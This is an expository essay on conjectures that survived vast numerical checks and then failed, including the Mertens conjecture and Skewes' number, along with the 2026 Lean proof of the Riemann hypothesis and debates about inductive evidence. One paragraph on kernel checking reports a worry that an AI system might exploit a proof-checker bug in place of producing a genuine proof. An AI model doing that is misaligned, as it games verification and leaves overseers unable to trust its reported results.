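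| Year | Source of the bound | The first exception is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Pintz's theorem with the 1985 value of y | exp(3.21 × 10⁶⁴) |
| 2006 | Kotnik and te Riele | exp(1.59 × 10⁴⁰) |
| 2014 | Saouter and te Riele | exp(1.004 × 10³³) |
| 2023 | Rozmarynowycz and Kim | exp(1.017 × 10²⁹) |
| 2025 | Kim and Nguyen | exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |

Kim and Nguyen made the largest recent improvement by checking many good alignments instead of seeking the single best one. A lattice can include only about a hundred waves, and the thousands left out can easily move the total above or below 1. So they listed 17,406 good alignments and added the remaining waves to each. One gave −1.007. The search took about half a day on one processor core. It also found near misses at smaller y, including −0.995 at 1.39 × 10¹⁹, so the bound may well fall further.

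Even the 2025 bound is a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits. Storing it exactly would take some 3.5 billion gigabytes.

The 2016 computation found that M(x)/√x stays between −0.525 and 0.571 for all x from 200 to 10¹⁶. The ratio reached 0.571 at x = 7,766,842,813 and did not exceed that while x grew more than a millionfold. It stayed well inside the conjecture's limits, with no sign of a coming failure, whereas in the case of Pólya's conjecture, L(x) repeatedly came close to zero before it first became positive.

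Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, cut the time for computing M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ from seven and a half months to 7.4 days. At that speed, going up to 10²⁰ would still take at least 200 years. Computing M at a single number is much faster, and Hurst found M(10²⁴) in 7 days and M(10²⁵) in 34.6, though the time rises about fivefold with each extra digit. M(x)/√x at those two numbers is only 0.007 and −0.08. Odlyzko and te Riele suspected that there are no exceptions below 10²⁰, and perhaps none below 10³⁰.

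To identify the first exception, someone would also have to prove that every smaller number obeys the conjecture. Johnston and Trudgian (2026), in *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums*, used this to argue that finding the first exception was out of reach. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would make M(x) large on average, so a proof that M(x) stays small up to some point also rules out certain zeros. If the conjecture held up to exp(10¹⁹), there could be no simple zero with real part above 0.51 and height below exp(10¹⁶). They first made this argument in November 2025, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open and people had verified it only up to a height of 3 × 10¹².

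The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 excluded all those zeros, so this no longer shows how hard the problem is. The amount of computation is still an obstacle. The fastest known methods for finding M at a single x take roughly √x steps, and near the 2025 bound the number of steps has more than 4 × 10¹⁸ digits.

### A curve that fitted the data

Kotnik and van de Lune tried to estimate where the first exception lies by extrapolation. In 2004 they studied the peaks of |M(x)|/√x, including peaks they found by adding up waves, and suggested that the height of the peaks grows like

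½ √(log log log x).

At x = 10¹⁶, log x is 36.84, log log x is 3.607, and log log log x is 1.283. Half the square root of 1.283 is 0.57, which agrees with the observed maximum of 0.571.

The curve reaches 1 when log log log x is 4, so log log x is e⁴, or about 54.6, and log x is about 5.15 × 10²³. Kotnik and van de Lune therefore expected the first exception near exp(5.15 × 10²³). But the 2025 bound shows that an exception exists with log x no larger than about 1.96 × 10¹⁹, at least 26,000 times smaller than the log x they expected.

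The curve is only about 3% too low at log x = 1.96 × 10¹⁹, where it gives 0.974 and the sum of waves is 1.007 in size. A small error in the curve's height hardly affects the fit to the data, but because the curve is almost flat, it moves the point where the curve crosses 1 very far.

Other mathematicians have proposed that the peaks grow like different powers of log log log x. Kaczorowski suggested the power 1, and Ng the power 5/4, which Ng credits to Gonek. These proposals describe long-run growth and do not specify a multiplier. If we choose the multipliers so that each curve passes through 0.57 at 10¹⁶, the curve with power 1 reaches 1 near log x = 13,000, and the one with power 5/4 near log x = 1,800. So three curves that agree at the end of the checked range put the first exception at numbers with about 2 × 10²³ digits, 5,800 digits and 760 digits.

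Spira's search gives some reason to doubt the two steeper curves, at least with those multipliers. At log x = 1,000 they would have reached 0.86 and 0.95, but Spira found nothing beyond 0.61 up to that point. A number with a logarithm of 1,000 has 435 digits, which is far too many to compute M(x) there, but adding up a few hundred waves is easy.

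## Skewes' number and the count of primes

Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x, adds up the density 1/log x. Its standard form is the *logarithmic integral*,

li(x) = ∫ dt/log t, with t running from 0 to x.

The integrand is infinite at t = 1, so one leaves out a small symmetric gap around 1 and lets it shrink to zero. The result is about 1.05 more than Li(x), the version in the earlier sections, which starts at t = 2. The difference hardly matters for large x. The rows below from 10⁸ onwards use Granville and Martin's counts.

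| x | π(x) | li(x) − π(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 |
| 10⁸ | 5,761,455 | 754 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 |
| 10¹⁶ | 279,238,341,033,925 | 3,214,632 |
| 10²⁰ | 2,220,819,602,560,918,840 | 222,744,644 |

The estimate is very good but too high in every row. Gauss found the same at every x up to three million, according to *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (Revers, 2025). The checked range now extends to 10¹⁹, as reported in *An analytic method for bounding ψ(x)* (Büthe, 2015).

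*Skewes' number* is the smallest x ≥ 2 at which π(x) is greater than li(x). Mathematicians have known since 1914 that such an x exists, but they still don't know its value. Some writers also use the name for the enormous upper bounds that the South African mathematician Stanley Skewes proved for it.

### Why li(x) is usually too high

Riemann's work of 1859 suggests that li(x) is really an estimate of something slightly larger than π(x). In this larger count, each prime adds 1, each square of a prime adds ½, each cube of a prime adds ⅓, and so on:

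π(x) + ½π(x^(1/2)) + ⅓π(x^(1/3)) + … ≈ li(x).

There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so at one million the squares of primes, each counted as one half, add 84. The higher powers add another 15. At one million, li(x) is too high by 130. The squares and higher powers account for 99 of this, and the waves from the zeta zeros account for nearly all the rest.

For large x, only the squares matter much. There are about √x/log √x primes up to √x, and half of this is √x/log x. Dividing by √x/log x gives the constant term 1 in the formula for the scaled error. Granville and Martin also list the error after subtracting ½Li(√x) from the estimate, and this error no longer tends to fall on one side. The corrected estimate is 1,050 too low at 10¹², 333,527 too high at 10¹⁶ and 4,783,163 too low at 10²⁰.

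So Gauss's observation has a real cause, as does the negative bias in Pólya's total. But li(x) would be too high at every x only if the waves always stayed above −1.

### Littlewood's proof

There was "overwhelming numerical evidence" in 1914 that li(x) is always too high, write Chao and Plymen, in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)*. In that year J. E. Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often. For some positive constant c, there are arbitrarily large x at which π(x) exceeds li(x) by more than

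c √x log log log x / log x,

and arbitrarily large x at which it falls short by more than this. The triple logarithm grows without limit, but it only rises from 1.33 at x = 10¹⁹ to 1.89 at x = 10³¹⁶.

The proof has to cover two cases, depending on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. If it were false, the growing wave from a zero off the critical line would eventually outweigh the steady term in both directions.

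If the hypothesis is true, the argument depends on how the waves start. With u = log x, the wave part of the scaled error is 2 Σ sin(γu)/γ. Every wave is at zero and rising at u = 0, so the waves reinforce one another just above it. Their sum is about 1.1 at u = 0.01 and grows by about 1.15 with each further tenfold reduction in u. At −u the sum has the same size but the opposite sign, so it is about −1.1 at u = −0.01, which would be enough to outweigh the steady term.

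A negative u is no use by itself, because it corresponds to an x below 1, where there are no primes. But the waves come back close to their starting positions at larger u. A theorem of Dirichlet guarantees that for N waves and any whole number q, there is a whole number U from 1 to q^N at which every wave is within 1/q of a cycle of where it started. Just before a suitable U, the waves add up to less than −1 and π(x) is ahead. (Littlewood also had to control the waves beyond the first N.)

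This argument only requires the waves to repeat an alignment they had at the start, so it does not need the linear independence hypothesis. The waves in Pólya's and Mertens's totals start at different positions, so lining up their peaks requires Kronecker's theorem and some form of independence.

Littlewood's proof did not give a number below which the first reversal must occur. It treated the Riemann hypothesis being true and being false as separate cases, and nobody knew which case held. If the hypothesis was false, the position of the first reversal could depend on a zero that nobody had found, and there was no limit on how far away that zero might be. Chao and Plymen write that the method provided no definite number "even in principle".

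Dirichlet's theorem gives an upper limit on when a fixed number of waves will return, but that limit is very large. With 500 waves and q = 100, it guarantees a return only by u = 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so x could have about 4 × 10⁹⁹⁹ digits.

### From a proof to a location

In 1933, Skewes proved that a reversal occurs below 10^(10^(10^34)) if the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1955, he proved a bound of 10^(10^(10^964)) without that assumption. The proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 makes the 1933 bound unconditional, but much lower bounds had replaced both sixty years earlier.

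Skewes had relied on a general guarantee that the waves line up somewhere. In 1966, R. S. Lehman, who had found an exception to Pólya's conjecture, instead computed the zeros and looked for a place where the waves line up.

Lehman turned a promising place into a proof with a weighted average, as Ingham had done for M(x)/√x. This one averages the scaled difference u e^(−u/2) (π(e^u) − li(e^u)) over a short interval around a chosen point ω, with weights from a bell curve. For large ω, it is close to

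−1 − 2 Σ e^(−γ²/2α) sin(γω)/γ,

where α controls the width of the bell curve. Lehman also proved a limit on the total error, including the error from using only finitely many zeros. If the average is positive even after allowing for this, the interval contains a reversal. The method requires the Riemann hypothesis only up to a certain height, which can be verified by computation, so Lehman's result did not depend on an unproved assumption.

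Revers gives the history of later improvements. Herman te Riele and then Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found much smaller numbers where the waves line up. After that, Chao and Plymen, Saouter and Demichel, and finally Saouter, Trudgian and Demichel narrowed the interval but hardly changed its location.

| Year | Result | A reversal occurs near | Zeros used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Lehman | 1.6 × 10¹¹⁶⁵ | 12,500 |
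| 1987 | te Riele | 6.66 × 10³⁷⁰ | 50,000 |
| 2000 | Bays and Hudson | 1.398 × 10³¹⁶ | 1 million |
| 2010 | Chao and Plymen | 1.398 × 10³¹⁶ | 2 million |
| 2010 | Saouter and Demichel | 1.397 × 10³¹⁶ | 22 million |
| 2015 | Saouter, Trudgian and Demichel | 1.397 × 10³¹⁶ | 525 million |

The margins in these proofs are small. In Chao and Plymen's calculation, the waves contribute 1.006569. This has to exceed the steady term of 1 by more than the possible error of about 0.0063, and it does so with at least 0.0002 to spare. On the original scale, this means that π(x) exceeds li(x) by more than 3.2 × 10¹⁵¹ somewhere in the interval. Near there, li(x) grows by only about 1/728 with each whole number, so even if no more primes appeared, π(x) would stay larger for more than 10¹⁵⁴ further numbers.

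Revers raised the length of this run to at least 4.6 × 10¹⁵⁴. But the interval contains about 4.5 × 10³¹² whole numbers, and the proof does not show where in it the run lies. Nobody can name an x for which π(x) is known to be greater than li(x), as *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) points out.

*The hunt for Skewes' number* (Smith, 2016) slightly lowered the location of the earliest known reversal, to 1.397166161527 × 10³¹⁶, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. That assumption is no longer an obstacle. Revers's 2025 paper tightened the error terms and narrowed the intervals from the two 2010 results by about a third, but did not find an earlier reversal.

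### Is this the first reversal?

Mathematicians have proved only that Skewes' number lies between 10¹⁹ and about 1.3972 × 10³¹⁶. Most evidence suggests it is very close to the upper bound.

Bays and Hudson plotted the wave sum for x up to 10⁴⁰⁰ and found several earlier places where π(x) might overtake li(x). Revers looked again with the first million zeros and listed 13 candidates below 10³¹⁶. The sum, including the steady term, is negative at all 13. It is closest to zero near 10¹⁹⁰, at −0.031, and is already −0.066 near 10⁴². In the Bays–Hudson region, it is +0.020.

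The waves beyond the first million could in principle close one of these gaps, but if they behave independently, their sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.0026. To close the gap at a given point near 10¹⁹⁰, the sum would have to be twelve standard deviations above its average. The plots could also have missed a narrow peak, which is a more practical worry. Revers's first pass used 500 points for every twenty powers of ten, and he warns that such plots may not show the true heights of the peaks.

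In a 2005 communication that MathWorld reports, Patrick Demichel put the first reversal near 1.397162914 × 10³¹⁶ and called the chance of an earlier one infinitesimal. *Correlations of error terms for weighted prime counting functions* (2025) calls Bays and Hudson's evidence for a first reversal in this region "convincing". None of this is a proof, though, and Revers expects that ruling out the earlier candidates would be very difficult.

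### How common reversals are

In 1994, Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated that π(x) exceeds li(x) for about 0.00000026 of numbers by logarithmic density, or roughly one in four million. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and the linear independence hypothesis, both of which remain unproved. If either is false, the share could be different, but π(x) would still overtake li(x) infinitely often, because Littlewood's theorem depends on neither hypothesis.

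A normal distribution gives a rough estimate of this share. If the waves are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.215, so a reversal needs a fluctuation of about 4.65 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, that would happen about 1.6 times in a million. The true share is about six times smaller because the largest waves have fixed maximum heights, which makes extreme sums rarer.

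Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance (2018) proved in *Primes in prime number races*, under the same two assumptions, that the share is the same among prime values of x. Testing only primes would therefore give a tester no advantage.

The first known reversal, near log x = 728, is not especially late when measured in log x. Reversals have a share of 0.00000026 on that scale, so we would expect them to cover a total length of about 0.00019 by that point. The centres of Bays and Hudson's interval and the 2015 interval are about 0.00075 apart. If π(x) is ahead for at least a quarter of the stretch between them, reversals have already reached their expected share.

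Other comparisons between counts of primes first fail at much smaller numbers. Up to a given number, primes that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. According to Granville and Martin, Bays and Hudson found in 1976 that the order first reverses at 608,981,813,029. In *A Wasserstein metric approach to generalized Skewes' numbers. I. Prime number races*, Bailleul (2026) treats such first reversals as generalised Skewes' numbers, each the first occurrence of a rare event.

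The share of exceptions does not determine where the first one falls. For example, the sum of 1/p over the primes p up to x is usually greater than log log x plus a suitable constant. *Correlations of error terms for weighted prime counting functions* gives the same logarithmic density for the exceptions to this pattern as for reversals of π(x) and li(x). But work by Büthe suggests that the first exception is near 1.9 × 10²¹⁵, about a hundred powers of ten below the first expected reversal.

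Gauss's observation also has an averaged version, which uses the integral of (π(t) − Li(t))/t from t = 2 to x instead of comparing π(x) and Li(x) at each x. Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi proved that this integral is negative for all sufficiently large x if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, averaging shrinks the high-frequency waves so much that the heights of all the waves add up to only 0.046, while the steady term is 2, so the waves can't outweigh it however they line up. In the original comparison the heights add up to infinity, which is why the pattern eventually fails.

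### What testing could have shown

Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture only a few years before the first exception was found, and a computer could then check that exception directly. For π(x) and li(x), the proof that a reversal occurs came 52 years before Lehman found a region containing one, and checking numbers in order would never have reached a reversal.

Büthe's computation shows how far out of reach the known reversal is. It adds up the waves from zeros up to a height of 10¹¹ at closely spaced points, then bounds how much the error can change between neighbouring points. This avoids listing the primes up to 10¹⁹, and the work grows roughly as √x instead of x. The computation took about 1,200 hours on one processor. At the same rate, continuing to the reversal near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ years. Even on a logarithmic scale, checking up to 10¹⁹ covers only 6% of the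 distance to the reversal.

The same computation gives a hint of trouble in the size of the error, though not in its sign. Büthe also bounded a related total in which each prime p counts as log p. This total is usually less than x by about √x, but he could guarantee only that the shortfall stays above 0.05√x up to 10¹⁹. The method's bounds are close to the true extremes, so the waves probably came close to pushing the total above x in this range.

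Random testing would do better if the range were large enough. A tester who drew numbers uniformly in log x from a range extending far beyond 10³¹⁶ would need about four million draws to expect one reversal. That many draws would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and about 11.5 million would raise the chance to 95%. If the range stopped at 10¹⁹, every draw would pass, however many the tester made.

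Drawing such numbers is easy, but nobody can count the primes up to a number with hundreds of digits. The tester could instead add up the first million waves at each draw. Four million draws would require about 4 × 10¹² terms, which would take an ordinary computer perhaps a day. But this would no longer be a behavioural test of π(x), because it relies on a formula for the error at numbers where nobody can observe it.

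## The Riemann hypothesis, where the checked cases told the truth

Before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, people had checked it for every zeta zero up to a height of about 3 × 10¹². The number of zeros with heights between 0 and T is close to

(T/2π)(log(T/2π) − 1),

so the checks covered about 12.4 trillion zeros, and all of them lie on the line σ = ½. This time the checked cases did not mislead anyone. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026, working with the company's model Claude.

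A computer can only approximate the height of a zero, but it can prove that the zero is exactly on the line. Multiplying the zeta function on the line by a suitable factor of size 1 gives a real function of the height, which changes sign at each zero unless it is a double zero. A program counts the sign changes up to height T, and a separate calculation counts all the zeros in the strip up to T. If the two counts agree, every zero up to T is on the line. This proves the hypothesis for a finite range, which is enough for some results, such as Lehman's bound for Skewes' number.

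### Four checks on 17 million lines

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the proof appeared on 20 November, when Alpöge posted a four-page note on a personal website and released 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. The code is a *formal proof*, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Reading all 17 million lines at one line a second would take 197 days without a break.

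The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified the statement and the proof a day later. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.) They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that had appeared eight days before the proof:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
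2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every step, accepted it, and so did several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

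The fourth criterion had become harder to satisfy during 2026. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that very few serious bugs had turned up in the kernel for many years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs and a short spike of discoveries followed. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen a system try this without being told to. Still, the kernel's good record had the same weakness as a checked range, because handling many proofs correctly does not rule out an invalid proof that the kernel would accept.

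Running several checkers helps if they don't share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. The proof covers every possible input and assumes only standard set theory. Con-leche and a second checker with the same kind of guarantee both accepted Alpöge's proof.

### What a person still has to read

No checker can confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement without an error, and the mistake would only show up when someone tried to prove it.

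A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can be proved. About 290 of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

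Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is about one line long. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each condition does. Without the condition excluding negative even integers, the statement would be false, because those integers are the trivial zeros of ζ and do not have real part ½.

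The formal statement requires that s is not 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. If Mathlib's construction had given 0 there, s = 1 would have counted as a zero off the line. It happens to give about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. Two mathematicians read the first version of the statement and noticed that it lacked this condition.

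Some other theorems have statements that are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, also has a formal proof. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Alpöge's library also proves the corresponding statement for *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders. Rubinstein and Sarnak assumed this statement when they calculated that the remainder-3 primes lead 99.59% of the time. Their other assumption, the linear independence hypothesis, is still unproved.

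The L-function statements are Alpöge's own, not Mathlib's, so they have had less scrutiny. Two of them cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. This restriction is legitimate but easy to overlook. Some L-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0, and the more general of the two statements would be false if it included them.

Some critics object to more than the wording of statements. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem comes to be believed only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their work. They were writing about OpenAI's release, two days before Alpöge's. The four checks are enough to establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't help anyone understand why. A rewritten version that appeared on 25 November has about 76,000 lines in its compact edition,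 short enough that someone could conceivably read it.

### Baker's case against counting instances

If the proof had never appeared, how strongly would 12.4 trillion checked zeros have supported the hypothesis? In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that checked instances alone give no support to a claim about all whole numbers. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), he restated the argument and then rejected it.

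Baker's argument combines three facts. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so any finite sample is a vanishingly small part of them. Numbers also differ in ways that depend on their size. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, and primes and squares become rarer further out. Finally, people can only check small numbers. Baker called a number *minute* if we can write it in ordinary decimal notation with at most one level of exponents, so even 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ is minute. Infinitely many numbers lie beyond the minute ones, and nobody can sample any of them. Baker concluded that every sample is biased and carries no weight. On this view, Pólya's 1,500 values were no evidence for his conjecture.

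Baker's critics mostly tried to show that the sample is not so badly biased. One common reply is that scientists also observe only things near us in space and time, yet generalise successfully. Baker discusses this reply, citing Walsh (2014) and Waxman (2017), and answers that we have no reason to think physical objects behave differently because they are far from us, but we know that large numbers differ from small ones.

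D'Alessandro (2021) attacked Baker's only example of a pattern that might hold for all minute numbers and then fail, which was Gauss's observation that li(x) overestimates the number of primes. Baker had argued that if the Riemann hypothesis was false, the first reversal might be as far away as Skewes' second bound, which takes several levels of exponents to write. D'Alessandro pointed out that a result from 2010 puts a reversal near 10³¹⁶ without any unproved assumption. The example had failed long before Baker used it, because Lehman's 1966 bound also needed no unproved assumption and has only 1,166 digits. The Mertens conjecture doesn't support Baker's argument either, because its first exception is below exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), which can be written with a single exponent.

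Gowers (2023) replies in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that the small size of the checked numbers matters only if there is some reason to think small numbers are unrepresentative for the problem. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, holds up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Tables also show that larger even numbers tend to have more ways to be written as such a sum. If checking only small numbers introduces a bias here, it is a bias against the conjecture, because small even numbers have the fewest chances to satisfy it.

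The tables also match a prediction. If primes behave like random numbers with the right density, apart from not being divisible by small primes, then an even multiple of 3 should be the sum of two primes in about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. The counts agree closely with this and with the model's other predictions. The model also implies that every even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ can be written as such a sum in more than 10¹⁵ ways, so an exception there would have to lack all of them. Gowers finds this agreement far more convincing than a list of even numbers that passed, because a precise prediction could fail in many more ways.

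However, a comfortable margin is not always reassuring. The Mertens conjecture is false, even though M(x)/√x also stays well inside its limits for x from 200 to 10¹⁶. Goldbach's margin is more reassuring because it keeps growing, while the peaks of M(x)/√x slowly rise toward the limits.

### Could a biased sample be better evidence?

Baker himself gave a different reply in 2024. He still thinks small numbers are a biased sample, but now thinks the bias makes them better evidence. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall within a proposed limit on human strength, that supports the limit more than 1,000 people chosen at random would, because athletes are more likely to exceed it. Baker argues that the numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes. They include the smallest prime, the smallest perfect number and most other boundary cases, as well as unusual combinations of properties. For example,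 0, 1 and 144 are the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers. A conjecture that fails because of such a property will probably fail at a small number.

This is a good reason to test small numbers when exceptions depend on special properties of individual numbers, but it doesn't apply to the conjectures in the earlier sections. The factors of 906,150,257 don't make it a natural exception to Pólya's conjecture, which failed there only because enough waves lined up. The first 1,000 numbers cover only a third of the distance to that point in log x, and none of them is especially likely to be an exception.

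Baker also appeals to how mathematicians behave. They usually check numbers in order from 1 and seldom sample larger ones at random, which would be odd if small numbers were poor evidence. But small cases are also the easiest to calculate. Baker's comparison of two equally plausible conjectures is more persuasive. If one has held for 1,000 numbers and the other for only a handful, it makes sense to try to prove the first, so the checks must provide some evidence.

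### Why the number of checks is not the weight of the evidence

Gowers follows Pólya in treating such judgements as roughly Bayesian, which means updating a probability as evidence comes in. Let q be the probability that a conjecture, if false, has its first exception in the checked range. Finding no exception there multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by 1/(1 − q).

Someone who starts at 50% should therefore move to 53% if q is 10%, to 91% if q is 90%, and to 99% if q is 99%. The number of cases matters only through q, the chance that an exception, if one exists, would have shown up by then, so ten cases can be strong evidence for one conjecture while a trillion are weak evidence for another. The 2007 argument in effect sets q at zero for every conjecture about whole numbers, which is hard to justify when so many false conjectures fail immediately.

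For the Riemann hypothesis, there were specific reasons to think q might be modest. Gowers reports Enrico Bombieri's argument that a zero off the line would probably be near a height t at which |ζ(½ + it)| is unusually large. Such peaks are rare, so the first exception could be very high up. Andrew Odlyzko, who had helped disprove the Mertens conjecture, searched regions where exceptions seemed more likely, including 175 million consecutive zeros at heights around 10²⁰. All were on the line. Those 175 million zeros amount to only about 0.001% of the number in the 12.4 trillion check, but Bombieri regarded Odlyzko's search as a more demanding test.

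Odlyzko was less impressed by the result, and said he would not be especially surprised by an exception at some great height. He warned that even the zeros near 10²⁰ are not representative of what happens much higher up. Selberg proved that the typical size of log |ζ(½ + it)| grows like √(½ log log t), which is so slow that checking ten times as many zeros barely increases it. The formula gives 1.30 at a height of 3 × 10¹², 1.38 at 10²⁰, and still only 1.97 at 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

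### Asking whether there would be a reason

A mathematical statement is either true or false, so it is not obvious what "probably true" means. Gowers's answer is that mathematicians are judging how likely it is that there is a *reason* for the statement. He connects reasons to truth through what he calls the no-miracle principle, that a surprising statement will not be true unless it is true for a reason. The principle applies only to natural statements, because anyone can build an artificial formula that follows a pattern for as long as they like and then breaks it.

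A long run of successes then needs an explanation, but the explanation may be a reason for the pattern to last a long time and stop. Gowers gives the example of

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

This is not a whole number, though its twelve 9s might well suggest that it is. Number theory explains both the 9s and where they stop. The number is the sum of a series that begins with 640320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny.

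The Riemann hypothesis and the Mertens conjecture show how much the search for reasons adds to checking cases. The same table of M(x) supports both. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, |M(x)| stays below some multiple of x^(½ + ε). The Mertens conjecture is that |M(x)| stays below x^½. With ε = 0.01, the extra factor is x^0.01, which is only 1.45 at x = 10¹⁶. No feasible table could distinguish the Riemann hypothesis, which is true, from the Mertens conjecture, which is false.

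Even before the proof, the reasons supporting them were very different. Mathematicians had already proved counterparts of the Riemann hypothesis for some other kinds of zeta function, and the same type of reason might carry over. People also later proved many of the hypothesis's consequences by other methods, and disproved none. Another argument starts from the theorem that at least 40% of the zeros are on the line. The zeta function arises so naturally that one would expect its zeros either to lie entirely on the line or to be scattered around it, so it would be strange if most were on the line with a few exceptions.

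The tables were almost the only evidence for the Mertens conjecture. Ingham had shown that it required certain whole-number relations, and nobody could think of a reason for them to hold. A counterexample needed many small waves to line up, which already explained the long run of successes. The no-miracle principle therefore counted against the conjecture, however long the tables became.

The principle is harder to apply without hindsight, because a true reason may support only a weaker statement than the one people have in mind. The squares of primes, for example, explain why li(x) is usually higher than the number of primes up to x, but don't show that it always is.

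A plausible reason can also be wrong. Baker mentions an argument once offered for Pólya's conjecture: every prime has an odd number of prime factors, and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so odd should stay ahead. If this were right, L(x) would be below −5.7 million from x = 100 million on, because there are 5.76 million primes up to that point. Tanaka's lowest value between 100 and 200 million is −17,847. More composites have an even number of prime factors than an odd number, which cancels almost all of the primes' effect. The error in the argument could be seen from the actual values of L, though not from the conjecture's successes.

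### The argument from Busy Beaver numbers

Some people on internet forums argue that even trillions of successes amount to only a few data points. They base the argument on Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a small table of rules. The *Busy Beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states can take before stopping, starting from a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The sixth is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

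On this view, checking a conjecture up to BB(5), about 47 million, gives five data points. Nobody could ever check as far as BB(6), so checking can never give more than five, and the 12.4 trillion zeros count as at most five data points.

A conjecture with a short description can indeed have an enormous first exception. A short program can check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If there is one, the program's length gives no practical limit on how large it is, because Busy Beaver numbers eventually outgrow every function that a computer can calculate.

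This can happen with quite natural rules. One example starts with 4, written as 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 in base 3, changing every 3 to a 4, and subtracting 1 again gives 41. The next terms, found the same way with any exponents also written in the current base, are 60, 83 and 109. The sequence eventually stops growing, falls, and reaches 0, although it seems at first to grow for ever. The number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

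But BB(n) describes only the slowest machine of its size that stops, so we can't infer much from it about how long most of them run. In the usual set-up, each rule for a five-state machine either sends it to one of the five states or stops it. If we fill in the rules at random, a sixth of all five-state machines stop on the first step. To judge how much evidence a check provides, we need to know how common late exceptions are among the conjectures people actually propose, and we can't learn that from BB(n).

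The proposed scale also does badly on known cases. On that scale, checking from 47 million up to the largest numbers a computer can reach adds no support. But these four patterns hold up to 47 million, apart from some small starting cases, and fail within that range.

| Pattern | First exception |
|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,257 |
| Von Sterneck's bound on M(x) | 7,725,038,629 |
| Primes with remainder 2 on division by 3 never fall behind those with remainder 1 | 608,981,813,029 |
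| Sun's lower bound | 702,469,704,523,413 |

Log x is a better scale for these patterns. It rises from 17.7 at BB(5) to 34.2 at Sun's exception, so the additional checking nearly doubles the range covered. The Busy Beaver argument is still correct that checking a thousand times as many cases provides much less than a thousand times as much evidence.

### How often do conjectures turn out to be false?

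Gowers calls problems whose smallest counterexample is very large "quite rare", but gives no count. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count counterexamples of any size and find 78 among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. That release was part of a wave in which AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026, according to djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

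The impression was quite different a few months earlier. In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems AI systems had solved were solved by finding counterexamples. He also explained that counterexamples are hard to count, because a result can be described as one even if nobody would normally do so. For example, Vinogradov's proof that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes could be called a counterexample to the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions.

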